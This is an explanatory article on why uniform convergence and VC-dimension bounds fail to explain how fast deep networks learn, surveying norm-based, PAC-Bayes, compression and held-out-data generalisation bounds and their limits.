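# Why uniform convergence fails to explain how fast machine-learning systems learn, and the basic learning models that violate it

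## What uniform convergence says and why learning theory relied on it

Uniform convergence is a condition in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs infer general rules from examples. It holds when, on a large enough sample, every rule the program might choose makes nearly the same share of mistakes as it would on fresh data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the idea in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and for decades it was the standard explanation of why learning from data works. It also gave upper limits on the error to expect at each sample size, and so an account of the learning rate, which is how fast error falls as examples accumulate. For modern neural networks, those limits are far too high to explain how well they learn. Some much simpler models learn even though the condition itself fails for them.

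The simplest setting is binary classification, where each input (a photograph, say, or a person's height and weight) has one of two labels. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every input. The hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses that the learner may choose from, or that its result is judged against. The learner receives a sample of n labelled examples, drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution over inputs and labels, and returns a hypothesis. The goal is a hypothesis h with low true error T(h), which is the probability that h mislabels a new example from the same distribution. The learner can't compute T(h) because the distribution is unknown, but it can compute the empirical error E(h), which is the share of the n sample examples that h mislabels. The difference T(h) − E(h) is the generalisation gap.

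### From one hypothesis to all of them

Take a single hypothesis, chosen before anyone has looked at the data. Each example is then like the toss of a coin that comes up "mistake" with probability T(h), and by the law of large numbers E(h) approaches T(h) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, puts a speed on this:

P( |E(h) − T(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Practitioners can trust a held-out test set because this bound applies when the hypothesis is fixed before it is tested on those examples.

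Hoeffding's inequality, however, does not cover a learner that picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an extreme case. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from there on. The learner stores its training examples, repeats the stored label whenever the same input comes back, and answers +1 to everything else. Its empirical error is zero, but its true error is one half, as bad as guessing, and more data will not help. The law of large numbers still holds, because any one of these memorising rules, if fixed in advance, would have an empirical error close to one half on almost every large sample. But there are infinitely many such rules, and the learner has picked the one for which this sample is misleading.

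What a learner needs is therefore a guarantee that covers all hypotheses at once. A class H has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size m such that for every n ≥ m and every distribution of the data

P( |E(h) − T(h)| ≤ ε for all h in H ) ≥ 1 − δ

The condition "for all h in H" is inside the probability, so the bound must hold for every hypothesis at once on the same sample. The guarantee is distribution-free because m may depend on the class, ε and δ, but not on the distribution. It is also two-sided because it limits the difference between E and T in both directions.

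For a finite class the proof takes a few lines. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. By Hoeffding, each hypothesis has a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nε²) of straying by ε or more, so the probability that any of them strays is at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

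ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000875, and the square root is about 0.03. So all million hypotheses have empirical errors within about three percentage points of their true errors. For one hypothesis alone, the margin would be 1.4 points, and for a billion it would be only 3.5. The approach is practical because the margin depends on the logarithm of the class size.

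### Why it makes the simplest learner work

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, means choosing a hypothesis with the lowest error on the sample. Write g for the hypothesis that ERM returns and h* for the one in H with the lowest true error. On any sample where all the gaps are at most ε:

T(g) ≤ E(g) + ε, by uniform convergence at g;

E(g) ≤ E(h*), because g has the lowest empirical error;

E(h*) ≤ T(h*) + ε, by uniform convergence at h*.

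Together these give T(g) ≤ T(h*) + 2ε, so ERM comes within 2ε of the best hypothesis in the class. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, separates two benefits here. One is reliability, meaning that the learner probably does nearly as well as the class allows. The other is that "what you see is what you get", meaning that if the class holds no good hypothesis, the empirical error will probably be high.

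In the agnostic version of the learning problem, the learner must come close to the best hypothesis in the class H, even if that hypothesis is poor. In the realizable version, some hypothesis in H makes no errors. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct", a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984) if some algorithm can reach any desired accuracy with any desired confidence from a number of examples fixed in advance, whatever the distribution.

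### VC dimension and the equivalence theorem

The union bound is no use for an infinite class, such as all the straight lines that split a plane in two. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by noticing that an infinite class behaves like a finite one on a finite sample, since n points admit at most 2ⁿ label patterns. Their proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size, called a "ghost sample". If some hypothesis has a large gap between empirical and true error, its errors on the two samples will probably also differ a lot. That difference depends only on how the hypothesis labels the 2n points, so the number of label patterns that H can produce on those points replaces |H| in the finite-class argument.

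How fast this number grows depends on the VC dimension, the largest number d of points that the class can label in every possible way, or "shatter". When n is at most d, all 2ⁿ patterns may occur. When n is larger than d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that the count is at most (en/d)ᵈ, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Since d is fixed for a given class, this bound is a polynomial in n, and its logarithm, d ln(en/d), grows only logarithmically with n.

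Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), work out the VC dimension of several classes. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot pick out the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4 in the plane, half-spaces in k dimensions have k + 1, and a finite class H has at most log₂|H|. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg points out that the rules built from the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can fit any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

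For binary classification over all distributions, four properties of a class are equivalent: finite VC dimension, uniform convergence, PAC learnability, and learnability by ERM. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) with linking VC dimension to uniform convergence, and Blumer and colleagues, who worked in the realizable setting, with linking VC dimension to PAC learning. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) traces the agnostic definition of learnability, and its extension to more general losses, to work by Kearns and colleagues and by Haussler in 1992.

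Surprisingly, learnability implies uniform convergence. To see why, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for every n there is a set of 2n points that H shatters. Let the inputs be uniformly distributed over those points, and let a coin toss fix each point's label. A learner with n examples has seen at most half the points and can only guess on the rest, so it errs on at least a quarter of the inputs on average. Yet some hypothesis in H fits every point. Since such a set exists for every n, no sample size suffices. The argument depends on choosing a hard distribution after fixing n.

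For some very irregular classes, the probabilities in the definition may not exist. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) shows that, under an extra axiom of set theory, finite VC dimension and PAC learnability still coincide for these classes, though a learner that merely fits its sample may fail. In *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to hypotheses that predict bounded real numbers. They measure a class's richness by its fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of high and low values with a gap of a given width between them. They proved that finite fat-shattering dimension at every width above γ is equivalent to uniform convergence up to an error of γ, and to agnostic learning up to an error of γ/2.

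So it was reasonable to rely on uniform convergence. If it holds exactly when learning is possible, theorists can establish learnability by proving uniform convergence, without missing any learnable cases. The idea also reached engineering. Sterkenburg quotes the 1989 paper in which LeCun and colleagues introduced convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits. They advised reducing the number of free parameters, partly because this lowers the VC dimension.

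### The rates, and a bound that means nothing

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the quantitative form of the theorem. In the agnostic setting, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors above and below. So with n examples, the excess error over the best hypothesis in the class shrinks like √(d/n).

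The error bound shrinks faster in the realizable setting. A hypothesis with true error above ε labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). The exponent contains ε rather than the ε² in Hoeffding's inequality. For a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, a union bound then limits the true error of any hypothesis that fits every example to about 0.0017, compared with the margin of 0.03 in the agnostic calculation. For infinite classes, Blumer and colleagues proved that max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ) examples are enough, so the error falls like d/n up to a logarithmic factor. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues showed in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that this is close to the best possible, because every learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples on some distribution.

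The general formula can be loose even in textbook cases. Blumer and colleagues consider learning what "medium build" means from men's heights and weights, where the true concept is a rectangle in the plane. Their learner returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. One can prove directly that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, which is 176 for 10% error at 95% confidence. The general formula, with d = 4, gives about 2,250.

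With large models, the bounds become too loose to be useful. If d is a hundred million, a modest figure for a neural network with that many adjustable weights, and n is 60,000, the size of the training set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then √(d/n) is about 41, so the bound on the excess error is around 4,100%. The realizable rate, d/n, is even larger, at about 1,667. An upper limit on error of 100% or more is vacuous because it holds for any learner. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would take ten billion examples.

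Tightening the constants in the bound would not fix this, because the lower bounds have the same form. For some distribution, a learner with a class that rich would need that many examples. The theorem is correct, but the digits evidently do not come from such a distribution. Sterkenburg notes that experiments showed as early as 1992 that far smaller samples can be enough in practice.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation as a partial remedy. It splits a rich class into a sequence of smaller ones, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3, …, and gives the k-th class a weight w(k), with the weights summing to at most 1. With high probability, every hypothesis in the k-th class then has a gap of at most a constant times √( (d_k + ln(1/w(k)) + ln(1/δ)) / n ), where d_k is the VC dimension of that class alone. The learner minimises empirical error plus this penalty. The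 method can handle the class of all polynomials, whose VC dimension is infinite. It helps with a network of a hundred million parameters only if someone can specify, before seeing the data, a much smaller class that reliably contains the trained network.

### Three different questions

"Uniform convergence fails" can mean several things, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind.

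If the distribution may be anything, uniform convergence holds for the whole class exactly when the VC dimension is finite. If the distribution of inputs is known, uniform convergence can hold even when the VC dimension is infinite, and metric entropy (how many hypotheses it takes to come near every member of the class) determines which classes are learnable.

Algorithm-dependent uniform convergence requires training error to be close to true error only for the hypotheses that a given algorithm outputs on typical samples from a given distribution. It can hold even when uniform convergence fails for the whole class. For example, suppose H is the class of all functions and the algorithm ignores its data and always answers +1. H violates uniform convergence as badly as any class can, but the algorithm returns only one hypothesis, and Hoeffding's inequality covers it. A defender of the theory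 can therefore dismiss a failure for the whole class because training never visits most of it, but can't use that defense if even the tightest algorithm-dependent version fails.

To guarantee that a hypothesis with low empirical error E also has low true error T, we only need T to be not much larger than E. This one-sided version of uniform convergence can hold even when the two-sided version fails. Suppose the correct label is always 0 and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each finite set F of inputs, include a hypothesis that predicts 1 on F and 0 everywhere else. Every such hypothesis has a true error of zero, because a fresh input almost never lands in F. But on any sample, the hypothesis whose F consists of the sample's own inputs has an empirical error of 100%. Two-sided uniform convergence therefore fails at every sample size, while the one-sided version holds with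 no gap. If the correct label is always 1 instead, the same hypothesis has an empirical error of zero and a true error of 100%, so the one-sided version fails too.

The three-line argument for ERM needs only the one-sided condition. It applies the upper bound on true error to g, so the bound must hold for every hypothesis, since g may be any of them. Hoeffding's inequality is enough for h*, because h* does not depend on the sample.

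Uniform convergence is a sufficient condition for learning, so its failure rules out one proof that a learner succeeds but does not show that the learner fails. The equivalence theorem makes it necessary too, but only for binary classification, when a sample size fixed in advance must work for all distributions. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state more broadly that uniform convergence is necessary for ERM to approach the best in its class, but that version needs a qualifier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a counterexample that Vapnik himself noticed. In a problem with a general loss, take any class and add one hypothesis that has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example. ERM then always picks the added hypothesis, which is the best in the class, even if the rest of the class violates uniform convergence. To exclude such cases, Vapnik introduced "strict consistency",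 which requires the lowest empirical loss to approach the lowest true loss even after one discards every hypothesis whose true loss is below some threshold, for each choice of threshold. Strict consistency of ERM is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, for each distribution separately.

A less contrived example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new input by majority vote among the k training examples closest to it. Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows with n, but more slowly than n, the error approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve, for every distribution. This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because Stone's result does not guarantee any particular sample size. The set of rules that nearest neighbours can produce has unbounded complexity, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a uniform convergence analysis of the algorithm "simply cannot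 work". Rogers and Wagner instead used stability in 1978, relying on the fact that changing one training example affects the vote only for inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours. This let them bound the gap between the true error and the leave-one-out estimate, which is the share of training examples the rule mislabels when it labels each one using only the others.

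## Deep networks: bounds that grow while test error falls

Training may never reach most of the functions a network could represent. Even with a bound of 4,100% on the error of a digit recogniser, uniform convergence over the functions that training does reach could still explain why networks do well on new data. Theorists have been trying for about ten years to identify this smaller set of functions and measure how rich it is.

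### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image-recognition networks on real labels and then on random ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, a small version of the Inception network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. It classified about 86% of new photographs correctly after training on real labels, but only 9.78% after training on random labels, which is no better than guessing. AlexNet and two plainer networks fitted the random labels almost as completely. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the full-size Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although the researchers had not tuned the training settings for them.

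This rules out any useful bound over everything these networks can represent. A class that can fit every labelling of the sample contains hypotheses with zero empirical error but a true error as bad as guessing, so no small bound on the gap between the two errors can hold for the whole class. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity fail too. This common alternative to VC dimension measures how well the best hypothesis in a class can match random labels on the sample. Its maximum is 1, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it must be close to 1 for their networks, which makes the resulting bounds trivial.

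The experiment is also evidence against the idea that training reaches only simple hypotheses, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. If the reachable hypotheses formed a simple class, empirical and true error would be close whatever the labels. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the empirical error would have to be high too, but it was almost zero. Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, doesn't explain why the networks generalise either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images, Inception's accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89% to 86%.

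Uniform convergence could still explain why deep networks generalize, because the hypotheses that training reaches on real data might be simple even though the ones it reaches on random labels are not. A bound could exploit this by measuring some property of the trained network that is small for real data and large for random labels.

### Bounds built on weight norms and margins

The size of the weights was the natural candidate for a measure of complexity to replace parameter count. A network with small weights has an output that changes slowly with its input. If it also classifies most training examples by a wide margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other), small changes to the weights don't change its answers on those examples. Such a network behaves like a member of a much less expressive class of functions than its parameter count suggests.

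To write such a bound down, take a network with L layers of width w. Let W₁, …, W_L be its weight matrices after training and Z₁, …, Z_L their random starting values. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. B is the length of the longest input vector and γ a margin that the user may choose. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give one bound, due to Neyshabur and colleagues, in this form, leaving out constants and logarithms:

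true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + [ B·L·√w / (γ·√n) ] × [ ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ ] × √( Σ ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F² / ‖W_k‖² )

The last factor measures how far training has moved the weights from their starting point, relative to the weights' size. Another bound, by Bartlett and colleagues, has the same product of spectral norms but measures the distance differently. Both use uniform convergence over all networks whose norms stay below given levels. The first bound has √n in the denominator, so it falls like 1/√n if its other terms stay fixed.

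### What happens to the bounds as the sample grows

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether everything else does stay constant. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using samples of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on one example at a time. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable. They set γ to 10, so the first term of the bound was at most 0.01.

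| Quantity | Dependence on sample size n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls to 37% of its value |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | at least n^0.4 | grows 2.5-fold |
| Product of the spectral norms | about n | grows tenfold |
| Norm and margin bounds | at least n^0.68 | grow nearly fivefold |

The product of spectral norms accounts for most of the bound's growth, since it alone grows faster than the √n in the denominator. The exponents are roughly consistent. If the five layers contribute equally to the product's growth, each spectral norm grows as n^0.2. The distance relative to the norms then grows as n^0.4 / n^0.2 = n^0.2, and the whole bound grows as n × n^0.2 / n^0.5 = n^0.7.

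These bounds grow with the training set while test error falls, which is a worse fault than being too large. A bound a thousand times too high could still explain how fast the error falls if it fell at the same rate. The old VC bounds are also large, but they at least shrink like 1/√n.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to fix the norm bounds. The growth persisted at larger values of γ. The distance from the starting point also grew when they trained with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow, even after every answer is right. They also considered measuring distance from the centre of the region where training tends to end, but this did not help because two networks that started with identical weights and trained on independent samples ended further apart as the sample size grew.

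They repeated the test on an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, and reported the results on the blog of Kolter's research group, Locus Lab. As the training set grew from 256 to 16,384 examples, the bounds for a two-layer network rose while test error fell. Setting γ to the median margin, which already allows for an error of one half, slowed the rise, and the bounds perhaps levelled off towards the end.

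The growth depends on batch size. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and a batch of one is unusual in practice. Nagarajan and Kolter argued that such a severe breakdown in an ordinary training method still pointed to a fault in the underlying technique. They then constructed learning problems in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous.

Norm bounds have since improved. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) proves one for networks with a single hidden layer. For each hidden unit, Lei and Xie multiply the distance its incoming weights have moved from initialisation by the absolute size of each outgoing weight, then add up the results. Using this "path norm" lets the bound depend only logarithmically on the width. It is a uniform convergence bound, obtained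 by bounding Rademacher complexity, and it applies to the trained network itself. In their experiments it was below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks, so such bounds need not be vacuous for shallow networks. However, a value below 1 does not show whether the bound falls as fast as the test error.

Other researchers narrow the class to the weights that a training run visits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) compares bounds in which the gap is roughly the square root of (complexity of the visited set + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n. The dependence term is needed because the visited set changes with the sample, and uniform convergence applies directly only to a class fixed in advance. Nobody can compute that term for practical training methods. Recent work replaces it with an assumption of stability, which means that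 changing a few training examples changes the visited set only a little.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised networks

The strongest evidence against writing off all bounds of this general kind comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s. It deals with a probability distribution over hypotheses instead of a single one. The user picks a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data. After training, the user picks another distribution Q, which may depend on the data in any way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h comes from Q, measures how far Q has moved from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

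average true error under Q ≤ average empirical error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. If a trained network still performs well when a lot of random noise is added to its weights, Q can be broad, and a broad Q has a smaller KL divergence from the prior than one that fixes every weight precisely.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, turned this into numbers for networks with more weights than training examples. Their data were 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. The procedure had four steps:

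1. Draw random starting weights, and take as P a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on them.
2. Train the network as usual by stochastic gradient descent.
3. Replace each trained weight with a Gaussian centred on it. Together these make up Q, and the network draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction.
4. Adjust the centres and widths of these Gaussians by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible.

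For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 and the average empirical error under Q was 2.8%. The formula above would bound the randomised network's test error at about 24%, and the sharper version that Dziugaite and Roy used bounds it at 16.1%. The actual test error was about 3.4%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%. On random labels the KL divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should. The bound therefore separates learning from memorising, which no bound over the whole class could do. But it applies to the randomised network, not the one that training produced, and results at a single sample size can't show whether the bound falls as fast as the test error when the training set grows.

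Later researchers proved much tighter bounds. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a bound of about 2.3% on MNIST for a randomised network whose test error was about 1.4%, according to a comparison of earlier results in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every Q at once on the same sample, so Nagarajan and Kolter count it as a form of uniform convergence, and their impossibility argument extends to it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, contrast PAC-Bayes with uniform convergence because the PAC-Bayes margin depends on the model that training found rather than on the class as a whole. Both descriptions are accurate, since the PAC-Bayes guarantee holds for all hypotheses together but its margin can differ between them.

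### Compression bounds

A compression bound is what PAC-Bayes gives when Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, and the union bound is enough to derive it. Fix a code before seeing the data, so that each hypothesis h has a description of ℓ(h) bits and no description is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^−ℓ(h) then add up to at most 1, so h can receive a share δ·2^−ℓ(h) of the allowed failure probability. Applying the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis with its own share shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

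T(h) ≤ E(h) + √( (ℓ(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is structural risk minimisation with description length as the penalty. For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network stored as a million 32-bit numbers gets a margin of about 1,360 percentage points. If someone can compress it to 1,000 bytes without reducing its accuracy, the margin drops to about 21 points, but the guarantee then applies only to the compressed network.

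Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed networks with a standard engineering pipeline and got the first non-vacuous bounds for problems of practical size. They called these bounds "far from tight". A sharp bound on ImageNet would have required compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size they achieved. On MNIST, their bound on the error was about 46% for a network with a test error near 1%.

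Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed networks further by restricting training to a small random subspace of the weights, so that a short list of numbers determines the whole network, and then rounding each number to one of a few values. This lowered the bound to 11.6% on MNIST and about 58% on CIFAR-10. They concluded that compression alone can explain many of the generalisation properties of neural networks.

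Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated each training document as one example and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters. The bounds improved as the models grew. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) acknowledged that the earlier guarantees held only for compressed variants of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text. The new bounds counted tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents, which makes the sample far larger and allows much milder compression. They were non-vacuous for compressed models of up to 70 billion parameters.

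Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, came closest to a statement about rates. They studied language models trained with the most efficient split of a computing budget between model size and data, which keeps the number of parameters per token constant. Because tokens in a text are not independent, they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for sequences, which compares each loss with its expected value given the preceding tokens. They found that the losses of larger models varied less and that rounding these models' weights reduced accuracy less. Both effects shrink the bound, and they used them to derive a scaling law for the generalisation gap. This law describes model and data growing together, so it is not a learning curve in the sense used here, which keeps the learner fixed and adds examples.

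### Bounds for the trained network itself

By 2026, researchers had computed small bounds for networks that they had neither compressed nor randomised. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, start from a simple observation. Let f be the trained network and g a simpler surrogate for which a good bound exists. Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

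T(f) ≤ T(g) + P( f and g disagree )

and the disagreement can be estimated on fresh inputs without labels. For a network with a test error of 0.5% on MNIST, their best bound was 1.79%. For one with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, it was 17.36%. A norm-based bound for the same two networks came to about 3 × 10⁸ % and 4 × 10²¹ %.

Their best results came from training the surrogate on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, so the bound does not depend on the surrogate's complexity. Surrogates based on compression gave bounds of 3.45% and 35%, and those based on PAC-Bayes gave 4.83% and 28%. These results also relied heavily on held-out data. For the compression bound on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on half of the training set, then used the other half to fit a compressed correction. The best correction took about 30 bytes and improved the network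 little, if at all. Most of that guarantee therefore comes from testing a finished network on data it had not seen.

Göring and colleagues openly rely on held-out data. They split the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. They classify the examples in the fifth part by a vote among their nearest neighbours, measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer (the list of numbers it computes just before its final answer). The network trained on all the data can be wrong only if the vote is wrong, the vote disagrees with the four-fifths network, or the four-fifths network disagrees with the full one. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these happened on 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2% of the inputs, respectively. Adding allowances for sampling error gives a bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the bound was 44.6% and the test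 error was 19.4%.

| Work | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Network that the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | 16.1% (two classes) | – | randomised |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | about 46% | – | compressed |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | about 2.3% | – | randomised |
| Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022 | 11.6% | about 58% | compressed |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | 1.79% | 17.36% | as trained |
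| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | 2.6% | 12.4% | as trained |

The two most recent rows show that small bounds for ordinary networks are possible, but they do little to support uniform convergence as an explanation. A test set of 10,000 labelled images would give an even tighter bound, with a margin of 1.4 points by Hoeffding's inequality. Unlike a test set, the newer methods let the final network train on all the labelled examples. The breakdown by Göring and colleagues also gives evidence about what good networks do inside. When they penalised networks for placing examples of the same class close together in the hidden layers, training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy collapsed. They list why training produces such arrangements as a question for future work.

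### Small bounds and the learning rate

Even a small bound may fail to capture how error depends on the sample. If a network's compressed size stays the same as n grows, a compression bound falls towards the empirical error like 1/√n, whether the dataset is easy or hard. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found something close to this when they examined the terms in the bounds of Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues. The KL divergence hardly changed with the number of training examples on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The compressed network's empirical error was large and rose with n until it tracked that network's test error. The bound was therefore tight mainly because the compressed network had a high training error, whereas the original network had almost none. This weakens the claim that compression explains generalisation, though the bounds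 remain valid.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure had a similar fault. When the training settings were fixed, its curves for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, although the true errors differed widely and fell at different rates.

Norms fared worse. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images and computed its standard path norm. With stochastic gradient descent, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the sample grew, faster than the test error. With Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step for each weight, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they cut Adam's step size to a tenth, the norm started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely changed across the three set-ups. The exponent of 0.68 measured in 2019 is therefore specific to one way of training. Another way can make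 a norm fall too quickly instead of rising, and in both cases the norm does not measure what controls the error.

Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the training method when the method changes the resulting hypothesis. But they prove that, for networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce exactly the same predictions at every step while the weights in one grow by orders of magnitude. A bound that depends on the size of the weights then grows enormously for that schedule, although the true error is the same for both.

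One PAC-Bayes bound did follow the learning curves. Let P be the distribution over functions that random weights produce, and let p be the probability that such a function fits the whole sample. Take Q to be P restricted to the functions that fit. The empirical error under Q is zero, and KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/p). How fast ln(1/p) grows with n now depends on the data, since random functions rarely match complicated labels. Zhang and Louis found that this bound was fairly tight, ranked the three datasets correctly, and reproduced the different slopes of their learning curves. They computed it for two-class versions of the datasets, using an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. The bound applies to a function drawn at random from Q, and it does not account for the training method or any features the network learns during training. Still, it is the best evidence here that a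 bound of this family can reflect a learning rate.

### What the sample alone can reveal

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, for overparameterised learners, no formula can take the training sample and the trained network and return a tight bound in every case. Suppose a class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples. Then every estimate of the true error computed only from the sample and the chosen hypothesis is off by at least about 1/8 for some algorithm and some distribution in the realizable setting. Such failures occur for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers.

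The 1/8 could come from an argument about the shattered points in the proof that learnability requires finite VC dimension. With d such points and d/2 examples, a learner facing coin-toss labels has a true error of at least 1/4 on average. But if the algorithm happens to suit the problem, it may label all the unseen points correctly. The sample and the hypothesis can be the same in both cases, so any formula based on them must give the same number. The safest choice is 1/8, which is off by about 1/8 in both cases.

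A formula that also takes the training algorithm into account can do better, but only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues proved that, for rich enough classes, an algorithm that learns certain subsets of the class well cannot have a bound that is tight for all distributions. One example is the class of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd. For an algorithm that learns a suitable subset of these functions, no estimate is always within 1/4 of the true error.

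Gastpar and colleagues believe that their theorem applies to bounds based on spectral norms, path norms and the flatness of the solution, and to some compression bounds, but they say that other readings have merit. The theorem rules out bounds that are tight across all algorithms and distributions, which is a strong requirement. A bound that fails it because it is loose for parity functions may still be excellent for photographs. The theorem also does not cover bounds that use held-out data, so the results of 2026 do not conflict with it. A tight bound based on the training sample alone requires assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on specific combinations of the two.

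## Learning curves on a single task: why they differ from worst-case rates

Engineers plot a learning curve by training one learner on larger and larger samples from one data source and measuring its error on fresh examples each time. The distribution-free rates d/n and √(d/n) instead take the worst distribution separately at each sample size, as *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) points out. The hardest distribution for 100 examples may be quite different from the hardest one for 1,000, so the bound traces the upper envelope of many learning curves and need not have the shape of any of them.

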